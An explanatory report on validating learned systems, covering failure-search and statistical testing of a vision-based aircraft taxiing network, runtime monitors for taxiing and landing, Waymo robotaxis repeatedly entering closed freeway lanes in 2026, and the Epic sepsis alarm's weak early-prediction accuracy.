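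Random sampling draws each test independently from a stated mix of conditions, without optimising for failures, so it gives a fair estimate of the failure rate for that mix. In 4,000 runs, 9.1% left the runway, an estimate accurate to within about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The Berkeley testers spread their samples evenly using a Halton sequence, which places each new test in a gap between earlier ones. Between 6 am and 6 pm, a simple version would start with noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am and 1:30 pm. This covers the day in relatively few runs, which made it useful for the shadow test. But the runs are not independent, so the formula for a series of independent trials without a failure doesn't apply.

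Cross-entropy search looks for the lowest scores by running a batch of tests, picking out the worst results, making similar conditions more likely in the next batch, and repeating. Fremont and colleagues applied it to the network that had passed 82% of runs. After about 1,200 runs, the search was placing 79% of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, up from 10% at the start.

This concentration helps find failures but distorts their rate. Suppose a network fails 90% of the time on that stretch and 10% of the time elsewhere. It fails in 18% of runs under the original mix, but in 73% under the search's final mix. A planner can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each run by how likely its conditions were under the original mix relative to the search's mix.

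A search can also miss whole types of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead focuses on estimating the failure probability, because a method that does this well also finds individual failures, including the most likely one.

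Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tried it on a small taxiing network of their own, which uses pictures shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They first ran 400 ordinary simulations under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline.

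The search then altered the pictures slightly, once per simulated second, trying to push the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline. Its scoring favoured small alterations, which the researchers assumed to be more likely than large ones, and heavily penalised any run that ended without a failure. When it could change each pixel by up to 2.7% of the brightness range, it found no failure. At 2.8%, it drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. At 3.5%, it found a less obvious method, turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. The aircraft left the taxiway only when it crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes, and from this the researchers learned where the network was weak.

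Julian and colleagues used "most likely" in a narrow sense, judging how likely an alteration was by its size alone. A separate tool chose the pattern of that size that would change the network's output the most. Dirt or glare would rarely form such a pattern. When the researchers instead used the most disruptive of 5,000 random patterns at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

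Another approach is to calculate every starting position that leads to failure. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, divided position and heading into a grid of about a million points. At each point, they had the simulator draw the camera's view and recorded the resulting steering command. They then worked backwards from the edges of the runway to find all the points from which the aircraft would leave the runway.

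In the morning, about 110 metres along the runway, the aircraft sometimes followed a painted marking at the side instead of the centreline. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly from the same position at night, because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. At other positions, darkness caused failures by hiding the centreline.

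The calculation produced the complete map in about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a full run from every grid point. Finding a single failure is much quicker. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to hit the side-marking failure once, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds each. But the tester would still have to recognise that one bad run among many had a distinct cause, which is easier with a map.

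### How many runs a guarantee takes

A planner can also get a guarantee by fixing the number of random runs in advance. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simulated TaxiNet with random noise in its pictures. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and 10 degrees off course. In at least 90% of cases, it had to be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing.

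They chose the number of runs with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. Imagine a curve showing, for every distance, the share of N runs that ended within that distance of the line. The inequality limits the risk that this curve differs from the true one by more than ε at any point:

risk ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

If the planner accepts a risk of β, solving for N gives

N = ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With an error ε of 0.1 and a risk β of 0.001, this is ln(2,000)/0.02, or 380.05, which rounds up to 381 runs. These runs took two hours. Halving the error to 0.05 would require about four times as many runs, or 1,521.

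The system failed the requirement because 90% of the simulated runs ended within 1.9 metres of the line, instead of the required 1 metre. Allowing for the error of 0.1, the inequality guarantees only that at least 80% of such runs would end within 1.9 metres. Proving a 90% success rate with these settings would require all 381 runs to succeed.

If the planner needs only that one claim, the formula for clean runs requires far fewer runs. At the same risk, the planner solves 0.9^n = 0.001 and finds that 66 successes in a row are enough. The larger number of runs supports a statement about every distance at once, including distances the planner chooses after seeing the results. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also used scenario optimisation, which needed 126 runs. The largest deviation in those runs was 2.25 metres, and the method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that at least 90% of future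 runs will stay within that limit. All these guarantees apply to one starting position on one runway with one kind of noise.

Mathematical proof can cover every case in a defined set. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to draw a runway picture for any position and heading, and joined it to the taxiing network that Julian and colleagues had trained. The combined network took four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels, few enough for existing proof tools. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway at a reasonably small angle would stay on it, and that one starting at an angle under 10 degrees would settle near the centre within 16 seconds.

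Julian and colleagues had caused the same network to steer the aircraft off the taxiway, but this doesn't conflict with the proof, which covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce. Those pictures don't include the altered pixels, and they may not include unfamiliar parts of the runway either. The drawing network learned from a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres along, well past the side marking that caused the failures Chakraborty and Bansal found. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the drawing network could reproduce its training pictures, but this check cannot reveal scenes missing from the training set.

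Researchers still use these networks as test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark based on the joined network, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses aircraft taxiing as a case study.

### Monitors for taxiing and landing

Researchers have also built monitors, the part of runtime assurance that rejects a network's doubtful outputs during use. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues added one to TaxiNet in a study with Boeing, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). The monitor checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. It accepted 82.1% of 11,108 pictures. The network put the aircraft's heading in the right one of three categories for 76% of the accepted pictures, compared with 70% of all pictures. In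 the researchers' model of the whole system, the monitor made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway.

The model also predicts that the system would almost never have to give up after a series of rejected pictures. With a limit of ten in a row, the chance is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. This assumes that each picture passes or fails independently. In practice, a shadow that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next, so long series of rejections would be more common than predicted. The model also assumes no distribution shift.

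More recent work concerns landing, where a network has to find the runway in a picture taken from the air. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways that the network had not seen in training:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for a normal approach.
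- An unfamiliar-input monitor checks whether properties of the picture, such as brightness, are extreme compared with the training pictures.
- A model-behaviour monitor checks whether activity inside the network resembles its activity during correct detections.

The table gives results as percentages of all pictures, except in the last column. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how often the network was wrong on the pictures the monitor accepted.

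| Monitor | Errors missed | Good outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the number of undetected errors by about half, but they also rejected 39% of the good outputs, and the network was only slightly more reliable on the pictures they accepted than before. Rejecting pictures at random would have left the error rate among accepted pictures at 20.2%, and the operating-conditions and unfamiliar-input monitors did little better than that on their own. The model-behaviour monitor achieved most of the improvement with far fewer false alarms.

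Dario and colleagues also damaged the pictures with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of pictures, and the unfamiliar-input monitor caught every error by rejecting every picture. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of pictures, and the monitor missed most of these errors, leaving undetected errors on 32.7% of all pictures. The researchers used simple monitors and a strict definition of error, so better designs may improve on these figures. They concluded that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

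Checking whether the network's outputs are consistent with each other may work better. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. The paper's network locates the four corners of the runway and estimates its uncertainty about each. A program then calculates the aircraft position that best fits all four corners. If no position fits well, the monitor rejects the result.

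In one common type of error, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When Valentin and colleagues artificially added this error throughout their validation pictures, the monitor's measurements clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. However, if all four corners are wrong in a consistent way, they may fit a false aircraft position perfectly, and the monitor would miss the error. The researchers say the system needs further validation on real-world pictures. The method also requires more measurements than the calculation needs. TaxiNet produces only a position and a heading, so a monitor would need another source of information to check them this way.

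### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

Fremont and colleagues' results for TaxiNet come from a simulator, and a network may fail there because of how the simulator draws images. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) propose a check for this. A tester writes a formal description of the scene in which the system failed, and a program searches labelled real recordings for matching scenes. The tester then runs the system on those recordings to see whether it fails again. This works only if somebody has already recorded such a scene, which is less likely for rare failures.

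Knowing the cause of a failure also helps in judging whether it could happen outside the simulator. Real aircraft cast shadows and real runways cross, so TaxiNet could plausibly fail in those conditions outside the simulator. It is less clear that the pixel patterns in the adaptive stress tests could occur there. Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft to check how accurate the simulator is.

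Track tests of a self-driving car provide some direct evidence that failures found in simulation can also happen in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes track tests of scenarios that researchers had first run in a simulator. They ran two scenarios that had failed in simulation a total of eight times. The car behaved unsafely in five of those runs and hit the stand-in for the pedestrian once. Eight runs are too few to estimate precisely how often simulated failures recur on the track. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of unsafe runs would be about 24% to 91%.

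The same tests show that a pass in simulation can also be misleading. One scenario was safe in the simulator, with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but on the track the car came within 1.94 metres. In another, the minimum distance varied between 3 and 14 metres from run to run. A false pass is a more serious problem for a planner than a false failure, because it can put a dangerous system into service, whereas a false failure wastes some engineering time.

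The TaxiNet tests have a gap of this kind because they did not cover light rain. X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when its rain setting was about 25% or higher, so Fremont and colleagues left out lower settings.

Researchers have not settled how to combine simulated and real tests into one failure rate. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) list open questions for self-driving cars, including the effect of simulator accuracy, when to stop testing, and how to estimate the remaining risk. Until there are better answers, a planner with a few days on a real runway should spend some of them on the worst simulated failures, some on conditions that passed in simulation, and some on conditions the simulator cannot render.

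## Waymo's robotaxis: closed freeways found in service

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, runs thousands of driverless cars on public roads, so its record shows how a learned system behaves in service after testing. In the spring of 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo changed the software and returned the cars to freeways, but they drove into closed lanes again that autumn.

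### The operating conditions on Waymo's permit

In California, a company that wants to run driverless cars must submit their operational design domain to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with another state regulator, sets out the domain that the DMV approved:

- Roads: freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways.
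- Speed: all speed limits.
- Weather: all rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road.
- Time: all hours of the day and night.
- Area: the parts of northern and southern California shaded on two maps.

This short, broad description doesn't mention road works, floods or police officers directing traffic. A car approaching a row of cones on a freeway at night is therefore within its stated conditions, and a mistake there should count as a failure within them.

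Waymo may narrow these conditions at any time, for example at certain hours or around certain road features. The DMV had approved the same list of roads, including freeways, by March 2025, but Waymo didn't open freeway rides to the public until that November, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). The conditions in which the cars actually operate can therefore be much narrower than the permit allows, and they change over time. After a car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a recall notice from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

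When a car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over. Like the monitors for taxiing aircraft, this safeguard helps only if the software detects that something is wrong.

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, reviews how Waymo looks after its passengers. Its staff approved the company's passenger safety plan for a larger area in August 2026, two months after the first freeway recall. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) leaves it to the DMV to judge whether the cars drive safely, so the approval is not evidence that Waymo had solved its freeway problem.

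### How Waymo tests before it expands

Waymo researchers have published much of their test method. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes tests of urgent situations that another road user causes, such as a car pulling out of a side street. The researchers collect scenarios from human crash records, Waymo's own test drives, and experts who know the design and the operating conditions. They build simulations from synthetic data or from sensor data recorded on a test track or public roads, and run the driving software in each one.

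The researchers compare the results with those of a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the danger. This standard is stricter than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. In a related Waymo study of reconstructed fatal collisions, also from 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

Before it releases new software, Waymo holds a readiness review. Reviewers estimate the risk that would remain after release and decide whether to accept it, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025). In its filing, the company also promises a "thorough validation process" before driverless operation in any new area, followed by continuous monitoring.

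Waymo drove employees and guests on freeways for more than a year before it admitted the public, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and created new scenarios by varying the surroundings and the behaviour of the car and other road users. The situations covered included traffic manoeuvres, system failures, crashes and transitions between freeways and ordinary streets. The article doesn't mention closed lanes, but it is a short summary and may have left them out.

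A closed lane differs from the scenarios that Kusano and colleagues test because nobody swerves or brakes. The cones may be in place all night, and the danger begins when the robotaxi drives past them. A system can be excellent at avoiding other people's mistakes and still enter a closed lane, so closures need separate tests.

### From the first closures to the November ban

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended on 2 July, gives the best account of the spring events. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and cars did so five more times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

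On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes with active construction, bringing the total to at least 13 entries. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo told FOX Business, in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, that it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume soon.

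On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with the company's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo's original report, filed on 17 June, described the remedy only as software improvements and additional operating procedures. According to the July version, the new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its checks for planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

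Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June every affected car had the update.

The failures resumed in the autumn. The federal filing for the next recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

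Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said they had kept entering closed freeways despite earlier corrective measures, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. News reports called this the second pause of the year, counting the one in May but not the restriction in April.

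On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems:

- Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the company was simply keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.
- The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

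Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall.

### What the filings say about the cause

In both versions of the June recall report, the box for the cause of the defect is blank. The description of the defect attributes it to the software failing to recognise the work zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For November, Wilkins quotes "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The article attributes this wording to the DMV but links to the federal filing.

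These explanations call for different tests. If the software doesn't recognise cones and signs, a tester can vary the spacing of the cones, the position of the signs and the lighting, and check whether the software detects the closure. If it recognises the closure but steers into it to avoid something else, tests with cones on an empty road won't reveal the fault, so the tester has to add a second hazard, such as a truck drifting towards the car, and vary its speed and distance. A remedy that passes the detection tests could still fail the tests with a second hazard.

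The filings also make it hard to judge whether the June remedy helped. The spring list has 13 entries in 38 days, and the autumn list has 11 in 40. But the fleet had grown by autumn and may have driven more freeway miles, so the rate per mile could have fallen. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which the June and July reports don't give.

The 13 spring entries are also less varied than they look, because they happened on only three dates. All the cars run closely related software, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably misread it too. Human drivers tend to make different mistakes. For the same reason, five cars that handle the same closure correctly provide little more evidence than one.

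Waymo also recalled its cars in December 2025 because they illegally passed stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether that remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the update. In both cases, a planner would want to know how varied the tests of the remedy were, since a fix can easily work for the incidents that prompted it and fail for similar ones.

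### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This good overall safety record doesn't conflict with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard.

A rare condition hardly affects an average. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, and work zones make up 0.1% of that distance. If crashes are spread evenly, one happens in a work zone. Now suppose the robotaxis have ten times as many crashes as humans in work zones, or 10, but 82% fewer everywhere else, or about 180. Their total is 190, which is 81% below the human figure, so the higher crash rate in work zones lowers the overall reduction by only one percentage point.

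The average also counts only crashes that injure someone. A car that drives through a work zone at speed and hits nobody adds nothing to the total, even if workers had to jump out of its way. Near misses like this are useful to testers because they are more common than crashes and can reveal the same fault earlier.

Finally, the comparison may not cover freeways well. In its January 2026 filing, Waymo described its human benchmarks as applying to surface streets (roads other than freeways). Its freeway service had then been open to the public for only about two months.

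The figure still matters in deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all. If it is right, replacing the robotaxis with human drivers would cause many more injuries on the streets where the robotaxis already operate. It is a much weaker reason to allow them on freeways at night, when road crews are out.

### Choosing which road scenarios to test first

Nobody can test every combination of road, weather and traffic, so planners rank scenarios. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, rates a hazard by its severity, by how often people are exposed to it, and by how easily a driver could avert the harm. A robotaxi has no driver to step in, so a planner can replace the last item with the chance that the software fails. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm:

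expected harm = exposure × chance of failure × severity

The numbers in this table are invented to show the method. Exposure is the number of times a car meets the situation per million miles, and severity is on a scale where a death counts as 100.

| Scenario | Exposure | Chance of failure | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.05 |
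| Plastic bag on the road | 50 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Driver on the wrong side | 0.05 | 1 in 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Lane closed with cones | 20 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 4 |

The closed lane comes first, although hard braking is 25 times as common and a wrong-way driver is far more dangerous.

The least reliable input is the chance of failure, which the tests are supposed to measure. If the planner had guessed 1 in 10,000 for the closed lane, that scenario's expected harm would be 0.04 and it would drop to the bottom of the list. A more cautious planner ranks scenarios by the highest failure rate that the evidence still allows. After 30 trials without a failure, that upper bound is 9.5%, which gives the closed lane a score of 38. This method prioritizes scenarios that are fairly common, harmful and barely tested. As clean results accumulate, the bound falls and the planner moves on to other scenarios.

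None of the autumn entries caused an injury, but that is little evidence of how severe the harm would be if a car hit a crew on foot at freeway speed.

### Importance sampling

A ranking helps the planner decide where to look, but a regulator or an insurer also wants to know how often the system will fail on real roads. The planner can test dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then use importance sampling to recover the real failure rate. A failure search like the one on Boeing's taxiing network needs the same correction.

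Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on real roads, and q(x) its probability in the tests. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The real failure rate is the sum of f(x)p(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ f(x)p(x) = Σ f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn with the test probabilities q(x). To estimate this average, the tester runs n tests drawn from q, gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n.

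Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets a closed lane. A tester simulates 1,000 trips and puts a closed lane in half of them. Each of those 500 trips has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the car fails in 25 of them and in none of the ordinary trips, the estimated failure rate is

25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00005

or one failure in 20,000 trips. If the tester had drawn the 1,000 trips in their natural proportions, only about one would have contained a closed lane, and the chance of seeing no failure at all would have been 95%.

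The correction relies on the tester knowing p(x). If closures really occur on three trips in 1,000, the true failure rate is three times the estimate. Like any weighting, the method can't account for scenarios missing from the tests. Rare, unexpected failures can also make the estimate unstable. In this example, an ordinary trip has a weight of about 2, so a single failure on one would raise the estimate about 41-fold.

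Zhao, Lam, Peng and colleagues (2017) applied the method to cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle, in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*. They modelled human lane changes with data from a large road study at the University of Michigan, then made risky cut-ins more common in simulation. They chose how far to skew the probabilities using the cross-entropy method, which Fremont and colleagues later applied to the taxiing network. They then weighted the results to estimate how often conflicts, crashes and injuries would occur in normal traffic.

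With this method, 1,000 simulated miles exposed the vehicle to as many challenging cut-ins as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. But the automated vehicle was also a computer model, and the study covered only one type of manoeuvre.

Later work extended the approach to heavier traffic and real cars. Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and dangerously at selected moments. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. Their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. It focuses on the behaviour of other vehicles, so it would reveal a fault with closed lanes only if the tests also included cones and signs.

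### How many miles a safety claim takes

The need for such methods became widely known through a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, the distance without a death is

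3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance required. In 2016, this seemed to rule out proof by road testing before launch. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven roughly that distance, but in service, with paying passengers on board.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. It also assumes that the same system drives every mile, but Waymo changed its software several times in 2026 alone. Strictly speaking, miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only if the change made nothing worse.

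The total mileage needed grows in inverse proportion to a condition's share of driving. If work zones make up 0.1% of all miles, 275 million miles include only 275,000 in work zones. The fleet would have to drive 275 billion miles in total to support the same bound on deaths there.

Counting closures instead of deaths makes the task more manageable. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it lets them back onto freeways. A planner has to define "reliably" as a number. Showing that a car enters at most 1% of the closures it encounters requires 299 different closures without a failure. At the invented rate of 20 closures per million miles, the fleet would encounter that many in about 15 million miles. But a 1% failure rate would still mean two entries in every 10 million miles. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000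 requires 29,956 closures, or about 1.5 billion miles of driving. Simulation can supply that many closures much sooner, provided they vary as much as real ones and include the other hazards that may have caused the cars to drive through the cones.

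## A hospital sepsis alarm: performance in a changed population

Distribution shift probably impaired the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used at hundreds of US hospitals, when their patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. But some of the model's best-known failures had other causes, and a tester who blamed them all on the change in patients would have chosen the wrong fix for those.

Sepsis is organ damage caused by a severe reaction to an infection. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released the first version of its sepsis alarm in 2018. The alarm uses a model that calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from data already in a patient's record, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters (visits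 or stays), according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Four measures describe how well such an alarm works:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm goes off.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right.
- The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

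Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### The test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the alarm in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The alarm's AUC was 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The alarm missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

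In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had counted whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also dated onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

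Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert score, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is a fair answer to the complaint about false alarms, but a higher score would also have missed more than two thirds of the cases. The reply doesn't apply to the AUC result, because the AUC doesn't depend on which alert score a hospital chooses.

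Hospitals had used the model for years before anyone outside Epic published these numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they don't see how the alarm performs across a population.

### Predictions that came too late

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study at the university that isolated the timing problem. Researchers calculated the AUC from scores the model had already given 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals. The AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood).

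All three calculations used the same hospital and model, so distribution shift cannot explain the drop. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicions. Clinicians order blood cultures and antibiotics once they think a patient may have sepsis, and a model that uses such data can score well by reproducing the clinicians' judgment. Any planner can check for this by discarding every prediction made after the first human action and measuring performance again.

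### The pandemic

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

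Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone, but this accounts for only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing 3,525 patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have equalled 14% of the remaining patients. The cancellations don't explain the additional 410 alerts a day.

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as distribution shift. They say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the extra alerts were spurious. A co-author chaired the committee that switched the model off.

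Their account is plausible, but the alert counts don't prove it. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and an accurate alarm should go off more often when patients are sicker. The evidence for shift is weaker than the evidence for late prediction. Pausing the alerts was defensible either way, because staff had little time to respond. Many hospitals had also designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

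### When the disease becomes rarer

An alarm's positive predictive value can also collapse without any change in how it treats a given patient. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the share of patients with sepsis, called the prevalence, falls from 10% to 2%:

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
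| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence π, the general formula is

positive predictive value = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

The share of alerts that turn out to be sepsis has fallen from one in two to one in seven, so nurses may reasonably stop hurrying to respond. The total number of alerts has also fallen, from 170 to 114, and a manager who watches only that number would think the alarm had improved.

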